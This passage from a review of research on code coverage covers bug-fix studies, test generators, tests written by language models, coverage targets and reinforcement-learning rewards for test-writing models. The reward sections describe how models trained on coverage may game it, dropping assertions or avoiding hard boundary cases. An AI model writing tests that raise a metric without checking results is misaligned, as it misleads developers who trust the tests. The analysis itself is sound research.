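Uncovered statements, blocks and methods needed about twice as many fixes as covered ones. The difference for classes was not significant, and a class counted as covered even if the tests ran only one of its statements. The correlations between coverage and fixes were again weak, with a τ of −0.13 for statements. Ahmed and colleagues therefore advise against relying on small differences in coverage, but they consider the division between covered and uncovered code a practical guide to where tests are needed.

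Among the statements that tests ran, those the tests also checked well had fewer later fixes. Covered statements with a mutation score of at least 75 percent averaged 0.58 later fixes, and other covered statements averaged 0.95.

In one comparison, however, classes whose tests covered every statement had more fixes than other classes, 0.90 per line compared with 0.24. The researchers call this strange. Developers may test their most troublesome classes most thoroughly, and this kind of bias makes these studies hard to interpret.

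The fix counts are also rough. A program classified the commits by their messages and other features. In a test, it recognised only 43 percent of bug fixes, and only 63 percent of the commits it labelled as bug fixes were bug fixes. An average of more than one fix per uncovered statement also seems very high, so the ratios are probably more reliable than the figures themselves.

In *The Impact of Coverage on Bug Density in a Large Industrial Software Project*, Bach, Andrzejak and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to SAP HANA, a commercial database with several million lines of code. They measured coverage 72 times so that they could match each of 16,215 bug fixes from one year to recent coverage data. If coverage made no difference and the tests covered 70 percent of the lines, about 70 percent of the fixes should be in covered code.

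Covered code had 51 percent of the fixes, uncovered code had 38 percent, and 10 percent were unclear. Even when the researchers counted the unclear fixes as covered, covered code had fewer fixes than expected in 70 of the 72 periods. They describe the reduction in fixes as not large. Outsiders can't calculate it because SAP keeps the coverage figures confidential. The method probably understates the difference, because a fix counted as covered if any part of it changed covered code, and the average fix had 23 parts.

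Ahmed and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for their results is that tests find bugs, which developers then fix. They accept that good developers may also write more tests for code that is already better. Bach and colleagues add that uncovered code may be harder to get right. Their examples include code that handles rare errors, such as running out of memory, and code with many dependencies. Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, found that tests in 27 Java libraries covered error-handling code less than other code. Some of the extra bugs in uncovered code might therefore remain even if developers tested it.

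When coverage is high, most of the remaining faults will be in covered code, even if uncovered code has more faults per line. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues measured the test suites of popular JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. Median statement coverage was 86.7 percent, and the median mutation score was 36.5 percent. In a project with 86.7 percent coverage, if uncovered statements needed fixes at 1.76 times the rate of covered ones, as Ahmed and colleagues found, 79 percent of the fixes would still be in covered statements.

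### Faults of omission

Some faults consist of code that the programmer should have written but didn't. Suppose the programmer of `fee` forgets that members get free delivery:

```
def fee(total, member):
    f = 5
    if total >= 50:
        f = 0
    return f
```

T1 (60, non-member) and T2 (20, non-member) both pass, and together they reach 100 percent line coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC. T3 (20, member) fails because the function charges 5 where it should charge nothing. But T3 takes the same path as T2, so it adds no coverage, and a developer working from a coverage report would have no reason to write it. The fault affects a quarter of all inputs, and a tester who wrote one test for each of the shop's rules would find it.

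A coverage tool can only report on code that exists. MC/DC requires a test of the correct version in which membership alone makes delivery free, but it does not require that test here because the membership condition is missing.

Just and colleagues provide a partial count of such faults. They examined by hand the 95 of their 357 faults that were not coupled to any mutant:

- 12 lacked a statement that redirects the program, such as `return` or `break`.
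- 5 lacked an argument in a method call.
- 4 lacked a method call inside an existing expression. In JFreeChart, for example, one line put tooltip text into a web page without first escaping its special characters.

Together these are 22 percent of the 95 faults and 6 percent of all 357. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers did not sort the other 262 faults this way, and another 37 of the 95 needed changes to an algorithm, which may have included missing steps. In the last two groups, the incomplete line exists, so a test can cover it and still miss the fault. For example, any test that displays a tooltip runs the JFreeChart line, but only text with special characters reveals the fault.

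The bug fixes in SAP HANA also suggest that missing code is common, since they added about 770,000 lines to existing files and deleted about 472,000. This is weak evidence because the added lines probably include new tests.

Faults of omission also complicate the studies of later fixes, because researchers must decide whether missing code was covered. Bach and colleagues counted an added line as covered only if the tests had run the lines on both sides of it. Ahmed and colleagues treated commits that mostly added lines as more likely to be new features, so they probably left out many fixes for omissions. If omissions are as common in covered code as in uncovered code, leaving them out makes coverage look more useful than it is.

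Mutation score may have a similar advantage in the study by Just and colleagues, who generated their mutants from the repaired versions. When a repair added missing code, some of the mutants could be in that code. A developer with only the faulty version could not have generated those mutants.

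## Do generators that maximise coverage find real faults?

A test generator is a program that writes tests. Many generators try to maximise coverage without any information about what the program under test is supposed to do. Their results therefore show how many faults a test suite finds when coverage is almost the only goal.

### How EvoSuite and Randoop write tests

EvoSuite, a generator for Java, evolves test suites with a genetic algorithm:

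1. It creates a population of suites made of random tests.
2. It runs each suite and computes a fitness score, which by default measures how close the suite is to full branch coverage.
3. It makes new suites by combining parts of the fitter ones and changing them at random, for example by inserting a method call or altering an input.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it covers every branch or runs out of time.
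5. It removes whatever the best suite doesn't need for its coverage, then adds assertions.

EvoSuite's fitness score uses branch distance, which measures how close an input came to taking a branch, as well as the number of covered branches. The number alone would give the search no direction, because most small changes to a suite cover no new branch. For the condition `total >= 50`, an order of 20 has a distance of 30 and an order of 45 has a distance of 5. EvoSuite converts each distance *d* to *d*/(*d* + 1) so that no single branch dominates the overall score. The two orders then score 0.97 and 0.83, and the search favours 45 because lower is better. The condition `member` gives no such guidance because it is either true or false, so its distance can't show that one input came closer than another.

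The search may well find (50, non-member), the only input that exposes the mistyped comparison in `fee`. But T1, with its order of 60, covers the same branch. EvoSuite needs only one of these two tests in step 5, so it may discard the one that exposes the fault.

EvoSuite writes the assertions by running the tests and recording what the program does. It would record the wrong charge of 5 from the faulty `fee` as the expected result. These assertions can catch regressions, which are faults that a later change introduces, but not a fault that was already there.

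Randoop, which builds tests by extending earlier random ones, has no coverage goal. If a new sequence of method calls runs normally, Randoop records the results as assertions. If the sequence throws an unexpected exception or breaks a general rule, for example that an object must equal itself, Randoop reports a possible fault.

Checking for exceptions and for violations of rules that apply to all programs can reveal a fault that is already in the code, because these checks don't use the program's current behaviour as the expected result. Fraser and Arcuri (2015), in *1600 faults in 100 projects*, combined such checks with EvoSuite's search for coverage. But the checks catch only some kinds of fault. They would miss a delivery charge of 5 instead of 0, which causes no crash and breaks no general rule.

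### Three generators on 357 real faults

Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, ran EvoSuite, Randoop and the commercial tool AgitarOne on the 357 faults then in Defects4J. For each fault, they generated tests from the repaired version and ran them on the faulty one. This imitates a developer who generates tests while the code works and introduces the fault later. The tools therefore had a correct oracle, as in the Randoop experiment by Kochhar and colleagues.

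EvoSuite and Randoop make random choices, so the researchers generated ten suites per fault with each. AgitarOne had to be run by hand and produced at most one suite per fault. The coverage column shows line coverage of the classes that the repair changed, averaged over the five projects and weighted by each project's number of faults.

| Tool | Average coverage | Faults found by an average run | Faults found by at least one run | Faults found by every run |
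|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgitarOne | 76% | 130 | 130 | – |
| EvoSuite | 58% | 82 | 145 | 38 |
| Randoop | 33% | 54 | 93 | 28 |

Together the tools found 199 of the faults (55.7 percent), but only 19.9 percent of the individual suites found the fault they were run against. The second figure is closer to what a developer would get from running one tool once.

Ranking the three tools by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by the number of faults an average run found. Suites that detected a fault also had higher coverage than suites that did not, with an average correlation of 0.40 for each tool. However, AgitarOne had an advantage because it spent more than three minutes on some classes, while the researchers limited the other two tools to three minutes.

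EvoSuite's results for the five projects show why its test suites missed faults. The last three columns group the suites that missed a fault by how many of the repaired statements they had run.

| Project | Coverage | Faults found by an average run | Ran none | Ran some | Ran all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JFreeChart | 68% | 37% | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Closure | 35% | 9% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| Commons Lang | 55% | 14% | 42% | 24% | 34% |
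| Commons Math | 78% | 40% | 23% | 27% | 49% |
| Joda Time | 87% | 31% | 6% | 27% | 67% |

In Closure, the main problem was reaching the faulty code. Nine of the 12 faults that no suite reached were in Closure. Some of its faults appear only when a test supplies a complicated data structure, such as the control-flow graph of a JavaScript program. The developers' tests create one by passing a short program to the compiler as text, but a random search is very unlikely to produce such a program.

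In Joda Time, EvoSuite reached most of the faulty code but missed most of the faults. The project depends heavily on the current time, and Shamshiri and colleagues suspect that EvoSuite removed useful assertions while checking for unstable tests.

Five faults escaped every suite even though the suites always ran all the changed statements:

- One in Commons Math is an integer overflow, which appears only with large enough values.
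- Another in Commons Math is a missing declaration that objects of a class can be saved to a file. Any test that uses the class covers this fault, but only a test that tries to save an object reveals it.
- Three in Closure affect private data, and a test would have to use the object in further complex operations to see the difference.

Weak assertions also caused tools to miss faults. For one Closure fault, the correct and faulty versions throw the same kind of exception, but from different places. EvoSuite and Randoop checked only that the exception occurred. AgitarOne also checked where it came from and found the fault. On average, a tool found 49 percent of the faults that cause an exception in the developers' tests, compared with 37 percent of those that need an assertion to detect.

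High coverage also had drawbacks. AgitarOne raised its coverage partly by calling private methods directly and replacing objects with mocks, and 46 percent of its failing tests were false alarms. Of Randoop's tests, 21 percent were flaky, meaning they could also fail on the repaired version.

Part of the problem may be that these tools target one criterion at a time. On Defects4J, suites that Gregory Gay generated for several criteria together were up to 31 percent more effective at detecting complex real faults than suites generated for a single criterion. Gay still describes generated suites as often ineffective at detecting faults, even though the coverage they reach has greatly improved.

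### Coverage-directed suites and random suites of equal size

Randoop often generates thousands of tests while EvoSuite generates a few dozen, so comparing them doesn't show whether aiming for coverage makes each test more useful. *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation* (Staats, Gay and colleagues, 2012) compared coverage-directed suites with random suites of equal size. The same group extended the work in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They were concerned with critical systems such as avionics, where a generator is a tempting way to reach the required coverage.

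Random suites often found as many faults as suites of equal size generated for coverage, and sometimes more. Coverage worked better as a supplement to random testing. When the researchers generated random tests and then kept a subset that preserved the coverage, these suites could detect more faults than suites generated directly for coverage.

A likely reason is that a tool aiming at one coverage goal has to satisfy only that goal. To make the decision in `fee` true, it can choose any order of 50 or more and leave every other input at a default value. Random tests vary all the inputs, including those that no coverage goal depends on. This fits the experiments by Hutchins and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which coverage worked well for choosing tests from an existing pool.

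The results also depended on the structure of the program. If a program computes its output in many small steps, a test can satisfy MC/DC for an early step while a later step hides its result. Suppose the shop charges nothing when customers collect their orders, and the program applies this rule after calling `fee`. Tests in which every customer collects could satisfy MC/DC inside `fee`, yet the final charge would be 0 whatever `fee` returned. A stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, also requires each condition's effect to reach something the test can observe. Gay and colleagues found that this partly solved the problem and could produce suites that detected more faults than random ones of equal size.

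### Tests written by language models

Language models also write tests from a program's code, but they can generate the expected results without running it. Zhao and colleagues used such tests to repeat two earlier studies: Inozemtseva and Holmes's size-controlled comparison of coverage with mutation score, and Papadakis and colleagues' comparison of mutation score with real faults.

They took 318 faulty methods from the 17 projects in Defects4J, and the repaired version of each. Their 11 models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite for each version of each method, given the method's code and some of the surrounding class. This produced 8,268 suites containing 101,123 tests in total.

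The researchers calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected in three ways:

- Pooled: they drew 100 methods at random, each with a suite from any of the models, and recorded the average coverage and the share of faults detected. They repeated this 1,000 times.
- Within a model: they made the same kind of draw using only one model's suites.
- Across models: they combined all of a setting's suites into one data point, which gave 13 points.

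The table gives the correlations for tests written from the repaired versions, with coverage averaged over methods. For the last three columns, the researchers kept the same number of randomly chosen tests from every suite.

| Coverage | Pooled | Across models | Across models, 3 tests | Across models, 5 tests | Across models, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
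| Branch | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Within a single model, the correlations were typically below 0.2. Branch coverage was a good guide to which model's tests detected more faults, but a poor one when comparing tests from the same model. Groce and colleagues found a similar pattern for SpiderMonkey. A common cause of high coverage and fault detection could explain both results. A more capable model may write tests that reach more branches and also choose better inputs and assertions. Raising one model's coverage would then not necessarily make its tests as good as another's.

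The weak correlation within a model is also weaker evidence against coverage than it appears. Each model wrote only one suite for each version of a method, so two draws from the same model differ mainly in which methods they include. Some methods are easy to cover but have faults that are hard to detect, which would weaken the correlation. The experiment doesn't show whether a suite with higher coverage is more likely to find a fault than another suite for the same method.

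The correlation of 0.86 is uncertain because it is based on only 13 data points. By the usual approximation, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.96. Even this range is optimistic, because two pairs of points each come from a single model with reasoning on and off, and branch coverage did best out of several measures.

The result also depends on how the researchers combined the methods. Averaging gives every method equal weight, whereas dividing all the covered branches by all the branches gives more weight to long methods. The second calculation lowers the correlation for branch coverage to 0.54, or 0.35 at ten tests per suite, and neither correlation is statistically significant.

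In the comparison across models, mutation score predicted fault detection no better than branch coverage. Its correlation was also 0.86, and 0.83 at ten tests per suite. This is useful for comparing models, since measuring branch coverage takes far less computing time than running a suite on every mutant.

Fixing the number of tests made little difference to the correlation for branch coverage, except at three tests per suite. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the size of a model's suite reflects how much testing a method needs.

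They also disagree with Inozemtseva and Holmes's advice that developers may as well use the simplest kind of coverage. Across the pooled draws, the correlations between the three kinds ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 when averaged over methods. When they added up all the methods' goals instead, modified condition coverage correlated at only 0.32 with line coverage and 0.40 with branch coverage. The criteria therefore gave partly different information about these suites.

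### When the code is already faulty

All of these correlations come from tests that the models wrote after seeing correct code. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with tests written from the faulty versions and measured coverage on the faulty code. Coverage then correlated weakly with fault detection in all three comparisons, including the one across models.

One of their examples is `StringUtils.equals`, a method in Commons Lang that should return true if two pieces of text have the same contents. Java has several types of text, including `String` and `StringBuilder`. The faulty version returns false whenever it compares a `String` with any other type, even if the contents match.

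The researchers gave the two versions to the same model with the same instructions. In both cases, the model wrote a test that compares the string "abc" with a `StringBuilder` containing "abc":

| Code the model saw | Assertion it wrote | Result on the faulty version | Result on the repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | the result is true | fails | passes |
| Faulty | the result is false | passes | fails |

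Both tests make the same call, so they cover the same code. The first detects the fault, but the second asserts the faulty behaviour and would raise a false alarm when a developer repaired the method. EvoSuite would produce the second kind of test from the faulty version.

A language model can sometimes infer the intended behaviour from names, comments or documentation, so its tests don't have to repeat what the code does. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which models given faulty code still wrote some tests that exposed the fault, though far fewer than models given correct code.

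Mutation score doesn't measure whether a model can find faults already in the code. Mutation testing starts from a suite that passes on the original program, so a team would have to remove any test that fails, including those that found a fault. Researchers instead need to give the model faulty code and count the faults its tests expose. Of the 16 earlier evaluations that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only the one by Huang and colleagues considered faulty input.

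### When every suite has nearly full coverage

Coverage can rank models only if their coverage differs, and it hardly differed in Al-Ahmad and colleagues' study of Python classes. Across the suites that ran, mutation score correlated only weakly with line coverage (0.11) and branch coverage (0.10).

Nearly all the suites reached nearly all the code, so the differences in their mutation scores had to come mostly from something else, such as their inputs and assertions. Reaching code could still be important despite these low correlations, which were calculated over too narrow a range of coverage to show much about what would happen if it fell to 50 percent. Because coverage varied so little, it would also give little direction to a model trained on these classes with coverage as its reward.

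Low coverage was still a warning sign, because the combination of model and prompt with the lowest average line coverage also had the lowest average mutation score. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, given a prompt written in the style of worked examples, averaged 89 percent coverage and a mutation score of 84 percent. Every other combination averaged above 95 percent coverage.

The results probably differ from Zhao and colleagues' partly because the programs differ. The Python classes come from a benchmark of small, self-contained exercises, while the Java methods come from large projects where some branches are hard to reach. The Python study also used mutants, whereas the 0.86 refers to real faults.

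The near-perfect coverage figures also exclude every suite that did not run. Averaged over the four prompts, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning produced suites that completed mutation testing for 78 percent of the classes, compared with 17 percent for DeepSeek Reasoner. Many of the Claude models' suites failed because the prompt capitalised a class name incorrectly and the models copied the error into the import line.

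This makes the mutation scores hard to compare. DeepSeek Reasoner had the highest average score of any combination, at 96 percent, but only over the seven classes for which its suites ran. GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning scored 90 percent with the same prompt, over 78 classes. If the seven classes were easier to test, DeepSeek Reasoner's lead may have nothing to do with the quality of its tests. Line coverage averaged more than 99.7 percent for both, so a team choosing between them would learn more from the number of suites that ran.

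## What happens when coverage becomes the target

To write a useful test, a developer picks an input that might expose a fault, runs the program on it, works out the correct result and asserts that the program produced it. Coverage measures only whether the code ran. When developers write tests to find faults, coverage rises as a side effect, so high coverage is some evidence of careful testing. If a manager demands a certain percentage, the easiest way to reach it is to run the code without choosing inputs carefully or checking the results. High coverage is then weaker evidence of careful testing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to raise it.

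Three suites for `fee` show how much work a developer could skip. The mutation scores use the same three mutants as before.

| Suite | Line and branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to `fee(60, False)` and `fee(20, False)` with no assertions | 100% | 0% |
| T1 and T2, which make the same calls and assert the correct charge | 100% | 67% |
| T1, T2 and T4 (an order of exactly 50) | 100% | 100% |

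A developer whose only goal is coverage has no reason to go beyond the first row.

Under the weak coverage hypothesis of Groce and colleagues, coverage and fault detection may rise together only because a better testing process improves both. If so, ordering a careless team to raise its coverage would not give it a better process.

Low coverage remains informative even under a target, because tests cannot detect faults in code they never run, whatever the developers' motives.

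### Shortcuts and how common they are

Suppose a project has 10,000 executable lines, its tests run 7,000 of them, and a manager asks for 80 percent coverage. The developers have at least three shortcuts:

- Run another 1,000 lines without checking the results.
- Exclude 1,250 untested lines from the measurement, which leaves 7,000 covered lines out of 8,750.
- Test the 1,000 easiest lines and leave the difficult code for later.

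The third shortcut produces real tests, but perhaps not where the project needs them. Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Productive Coverage* that established coverage measures treat every line or branch as equally important. A line that prints a debugging message counts as much as one that calculates a payment.

A target can also discourage good changes. If the tests cover 8,000 of the project's 10,000 lines and a programmer simplifies the code by deleting 500 covered lines, coverage falls from 80 to 78.9 percent. The tests are no worse, but the project now misses its target.

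Most of the evidence that developers take these shortcuts is anecdotal. *Code coverage is a useless target measure* (2015), a post on blog.ploeh.dk, argues from examples that coverage goals make code worse. The software company Cognitect took dozens of projects to full coverage, and its *How To Fail With 100% Test Coverage* lists the problems that remained, including tests that specify too little or too much. Wayne Roseberry of Microsoft presents real reports of 100 percent coverage that he considers entirely useless. These accounts show that full coverage can accompany poor tests, but they don't measure how often a target is the cause.

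Larger studies have reported patterns that the shortcuts would produce. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that 9 percent of the methods they analysed were pseudo-tested, and Lima and colleagues found that tests covered error-handling code less than other code. But even without a coverage target, developers may forget assertions or avoid code that is hard to test. Exclusions are also hard to interpret, because a comment that hides untested code looks the same as one that excludes dead code.

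Snapshot tests are a common way to get coverage with little effort. The tool saves the program's first output as the expected result without checking it, and when the output changes, a developer can replace the saved copy without editing the test. Fujita and colleagues found high coverage but low mutation scores in projects with such tests. They also surveyed developers who use snapshot tests, of whom 53 percent named ease of implementation as an advantage and 28 percent had difficulty reviewing large sets of results. Still, the projects' test suites detected about 1.3 times as many mutants with snapshot tests as without them, so coverage gained with little effort may still be useful. The study did not examine whether the projects had coverage targets.

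Comparing mutation scores before and after teams adopt a coverage target would be better evidence. If coverage rose while the mutation score of covered code fell, the target would be a likely cause.

### Google's case for coverage goals

Google measures coverage at a very large scale but leaves most decisions about targets to individual teams. Ivanković (2014) described an early, optional system, at a time when opinion ranged from enforcing a percentage on all code to regarding coverage as harmful. By 2019, Google was computing coverage for a billion lines of code every day, in seven programming languages (Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues, *Code Coverage at Google*, 2019). An important feature of the system is that it reports coverage for each proposed change during code review, when another developer checks the change.

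Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) report that Google's guidelines rate 60 percent coverage of a whole project as "acceptable", 75 percent as "commendable" and 90 percent as "exemplary". For each change, they consider 90 percent a good minimum and 99 percent a reasonable goal. They advise against requiring the same percentage of every team, because the right amount of testing depends on how important the code is, how often it changes and how long it will last.

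A coverage goal for each change keeps programmers from making up for untested new lines by testing easy code elsewhere. Those lines barely lower the coverage of a large project, but they count fully against the change. Programmers could still meet the goal by writing tests without assertions or by excluding code from the measurement, so the reviewer has to watch for both.

Arguelles and colleagues make three main arguments for measuring and raising coverage:

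- Low coverage guarantees that large parts of a product go untested each time a team releases it.
- Reviewers who see which lines ran can discuss whether the remaining lines matter. In the authors' experience, this makes reviews faster and easier, and helps developers make sure that tests cover the most important code.
- Teams that take coverage seriously start designing code that is easier to test, which improves quality in the long run.

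The first argument is sound, at least for automated tests. The other two rest on experience at large software companies, and the authors call it an open research question whether coverage alone reduces defects. For *Code Coverage at Google*, Ivanković and colleagues surveyed 3,000 developers, of whom 512 responded. Such a survey is good evidence of whether developers find coverage useful, but it can't establish that coverage prevents faults. Developers who like the tool may also be more likely to reply.

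Arguelles and colleagues recommend that teams block releases that fall short of their coverage standards, but warn that engineers may treat the number as a box to tick and stop once they reach it. They add that pressure to hit a metric almost never has the desired result. Their solution is to let each team choose its own rule, such as a fixed percentage, a minimum for new code only, or a ban on any drop from the previous version.

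Some practitioners discourage teams from working hard to raise coverage from 90 to 95 percent, because they believe the gains shrink beyond a certain point. Hutchins and colleagues found the reverse in a 1994 experiment, where fault detection rose most steeply above 90 percent. Both views can be right if, over the last few points of coverage, the work grows faster than the number of faults found. The experiment can't settle this, because it did not measure the effort of writing tests.

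### Deciding when to stop testing

Groce and colleagues begin by asking how testers can decide whether a suite is good enough to stop testing, which is the purpose of a coverage target. Coverage is particularly attractive when every test passes, since the program may be correct or the tests may be weak. Even a moderate correlation with fault detection would be useful here. If τ is 0.3, the suite with higher coverage is about twice as likely to be better at detecting faults than the other suite as it is to be worse.

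In 2014, some researchers considered it an open question whether coverage correlated with fault detection, and called it dangerous to require coverage without such a correlation. A team can also stop testing when it runs out of time or money, or when further testing finds few bugs for its cost. The number of tests is a poor substitute for coverage because it is even easier to abuse.

Groce and colleagues recommend that testers who must meet a required coverage level try to write a good suite that also reaches it, rather than what they call "testing to the test". This advice fits the experiments by Staats, Gay and colleagues, in which coverage worked better for selecting tests than for generating them. It also resembles the aviation rule that every added test must come from a requirement.

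The software tester Brian Marick similarly writes in *How to Misuse Code Coverage* that coverage tools help only if people use them to "enhance thought, not replace it", a line quoted in *Flaws in coverage measurement*. Martin Fowler's *Test Coverage* quotes another of Marick's remarks, that if coverage reveals a weakness in part of a test suite, that part probably has other weaknesses that coverage can't detect. An uncovered branch is therefore a reason to rethink the tests for the surrounding code. A developer who just writes a quick test for that branch removes the warning but may leave the other weaknesses in place. Fowler adds that coverage is of little value to managers, because it takes technical knowledge to judge whether the tests are good or the uncovered code is a problem.

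Using coverage only to find gaps is the cautious approach, but Groce and colleagues point out that it too rests on an assumption, namely that testing the uncovered code would often have revealed real bugs. They discuss two famous security faults:

- Apple's "goto fail" bug was a duplicated line that made the program skip a security check on the server's identity. No test could run the skipped lines, so a coverage report would have shown the gap. But a team with an 80 percent target could have left those lines uncovered, and a tester might have dismissed them as hard to test.
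- The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, let an attacker read private memory by sending a message that lied about its own length. Ordinary tests could run every line involved without exposing the fault. Groce and colleagues found that a common mutation tool for C would not have helped either.

Later bug-fix studies by Ahmed and colleagues and by Bach and colleagues give the cautious approach more support than it had in 2014, but neither study shows how many bugs in uncovered code a test would have caught.

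Even a perfect search for gaps in coverage would miss faults of omission, where necessary code was never written. In an example from Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008), a program handles fatal errors but treats recoverable ones as success. The test that exposes this bug adds no coverage, so a developer working towards a target would see the test as redundant.

A blog that had called coverage a useless target later published *100% coverage is not that trivial* (2025), which complains that people have shortened this message to the incorrect claim that coverage is useless.

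### Coverage as a reward for models that write tests

AI developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write tests. The model writes several test suites for the same function, a program scores each one, and training makes suites with above-average scores more likely. If the score is coverage, training pushes the model towards whatever raises coverage, with no manager or reviewer judging the tests in between. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) treat coverage as a signal that encourages exploration. For test generation, they recommend adding it to a main reward based on the results of running the tests.

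Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ASTOR*, give coverage a larger role. They train one model on four programming tasks, including writing unit tests for Java methods. The reward for a test suite that compiles and has the right format is:

0.5 × (line coverage + branch coverage)/2 + 0.5

The second 0.5 is for the format. A suite with 80 percent line coverage and 60 percent branch coverage therefore receives a reward of 0.85. The formula does not account for whether the tests pass or what they assert, so removing every assertion would leave the reward at 0.85, as long as the assertions ran no extra code.

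Training one base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, raised the line coverage of its tests on Defects4J from 24.4 to 32.3 percent, and the share of suites that compiled from 49.3 to 55.7 percent. The researchers did not report how many of the real faults in Defects4J the tests found. They also did not examine whether the model gamed the reward, so the results could reflect better tests or tests that merely run more code.

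Another of the four tasks, writing messages that describe code changes, shows why such a check would be worthwhile. The reward measured how much wording a message shared with a human-written one. A model trained only on this task scored higher than ASTOR on BLEU, one of the measures of shared wording (41.2 against 35.2), but a language model acting as judge rated its messages lower (2.88 against 3.08 out of 4).

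Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, reported a problem with a coverage reward. They trained a small model to write tests for choosing among several candidate programs. During training, they ran its tests on a correct program. The reward was −2 if the tests crashed, −1.5 if they ran but expected a wrong result, and equal to their coverage, from 0 to 1, if they passed. The model received a separate reward for format.

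The researchers found that the model favoured "happy-path" tests, which use ordinary inputs, and overlooked many boundary conditions. They blamed the weak incentive to improve coverage that was already high. Under a linear reward, each percentage point is worth the same, but the last few are usually the hardest to get. They therefore replaced coverage *c* in the reward with:

(e^(α*c*) − 1)/(e^α − 1)

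The constant α is positive and controls how sharply the reward rises near full coverage. The table uses α = 3 as an example:

| Coverage | Linear reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The penalty for a wrong expected result also encourages the model to write easy tests. Suppose a suite passes with 80 percent coverage, and one more boundary case would raise coverage to 90 percent. If the model gets the expected result wrong, the reward drops to −1.5. With the linear reward, adding the case raises the average reward only if the expected result is right at least 96 percent of the time. The exponential reward lowers this threshold to 91 percent, which still leaves a strong incentive to avoid difficult cases.

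Shi and colleagues also adjusted the reward for the complexity of the code, giving more for passing tests of difficult functions and a smaller penalty for failing ones. They compared the versions on MBPP+ and HumanEval+, two sets of short Python problems:

| Reward | MBPP+ branch coverage | MBPP+ assertions per suite | HumanEval+ branch coverage | HumanEval+ assertions per suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
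| Linear | 89.8% | 3.75 | 94.8% | 3.64 |
| Exponential | 96.8% | 3.08 | 97.4% | 2.75 |
| Exponential, adjusted for complexity | 97.4% | 3.13 | 97.5% | 2.41 |

The rise in coverage supports the researchers' explanation, although they did not count happy-path tests directly. The same change reduced the number of assertions, which they regard as an advantage because it cuts redundant checks. They suggest that the model writes only as many assertions as it needs for coverage because each extra one risks a failure.

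That is close to what critics of coverage targets would predict. Zhang and Mesbah found that suites with more assertions tend to kill more mutants, so the drop in assertions could mean weaker tests. But the missing assertions may have been redundant, and the finished model's tests did help to pick out correct programs. On MBPP+, random selection among programs written by GPT-4o-mini was correct 71.3 percent of the time, and selection using the tests was correct 76.9 percent of the time. The researchers did not measure mutation score, which would help to settle whether the tests were weaker, but they suggest adding mutation in future work to make the tests better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

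A stronger coverage reward can help when a model writes only happy-path tests, because the model could still cover more code. It won't help if the model has stopped checking results, because adding assertions doesn't increase the reward.

### Rewarding tests for killing mutants

Unlike coverage, a mutation score can reveal missing checks. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) give the example of a fully covered function that copies text into a new buffer. Its only test asserts that the result is not null, so it still passes when a mutation tool deletes the line that copies the text.

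*Ockhamareto* gives coverage no weight for this reason. Its basic reward for a suite is:

0.2 × share of tests that pass on the correct program + 0.8 × mutation score

The three suites for `fee` at the start of this section would earn 0.20, 0.73 and 1.00, but a reward based on line and branch coverage would score them all the same. The researchers argue that coverage is closely related to mutation score but weaker, and that rewarding it encourages assertions such as `f(x) is not None`, which run a line without checking what it does. This is a prediction, since they did not report training a model on coverage to test it.

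The researchers compared four versions of a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,126 Python functions, counting at most the first five tests in each suite. MIST-RL, an earlier method, writes one test at a time and rewards each for killing new mutants.

| Training | Mutation score | Branch coverage | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 20.5% | 2.53 |
| Basic reward only | 18.9% | 28.7% | 3.43 |
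| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 45.9% | 4.67 |
| Full Ockhamareto method | 49.9% | 62.7% | 2.60 |

Branch coverage tripled under the full method even though coverage was not part of the reward, because a test can kill only the mutants it reaches. But most of the improvement can't have come from replacing coverage with mutation score, since the basic reward alone raised the mutation score by only 4.4 points. The full method also gives a bonus to suites that no other suite in the group beats on both quality and size, and it credits each test for the mutants it is the first to kill.

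Mutation score can become a target too. The researchers used the same mutation tool for training and for most of their evaluation, so the model could have learned to catch that tool's changes specifically. One benchmark instead used incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. The share of these programs that the tests rejected rose from 11.6 to 44.6 percent, which is good evidence that the improvement extends to human mistakes.

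The main practical obstacle is computing time. The researchers cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to about one second by preparing the mutants in advance and reusing them.

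## Covering the reference solution and judging other programs

For each task in a training set, developers usually have one program that they take as correct, called the reference solution, and they measure the reward suite's coverage by running its tests on that program. KodCode's 100 percent branch coverage was measured this way. During training, the same tests run on thousands of candidate programs, the model's attempts at the task, which did not exist when developers measured coverage. A candidate can have different branches from the reference solution, and its faults can be in code that has no counterpart there.

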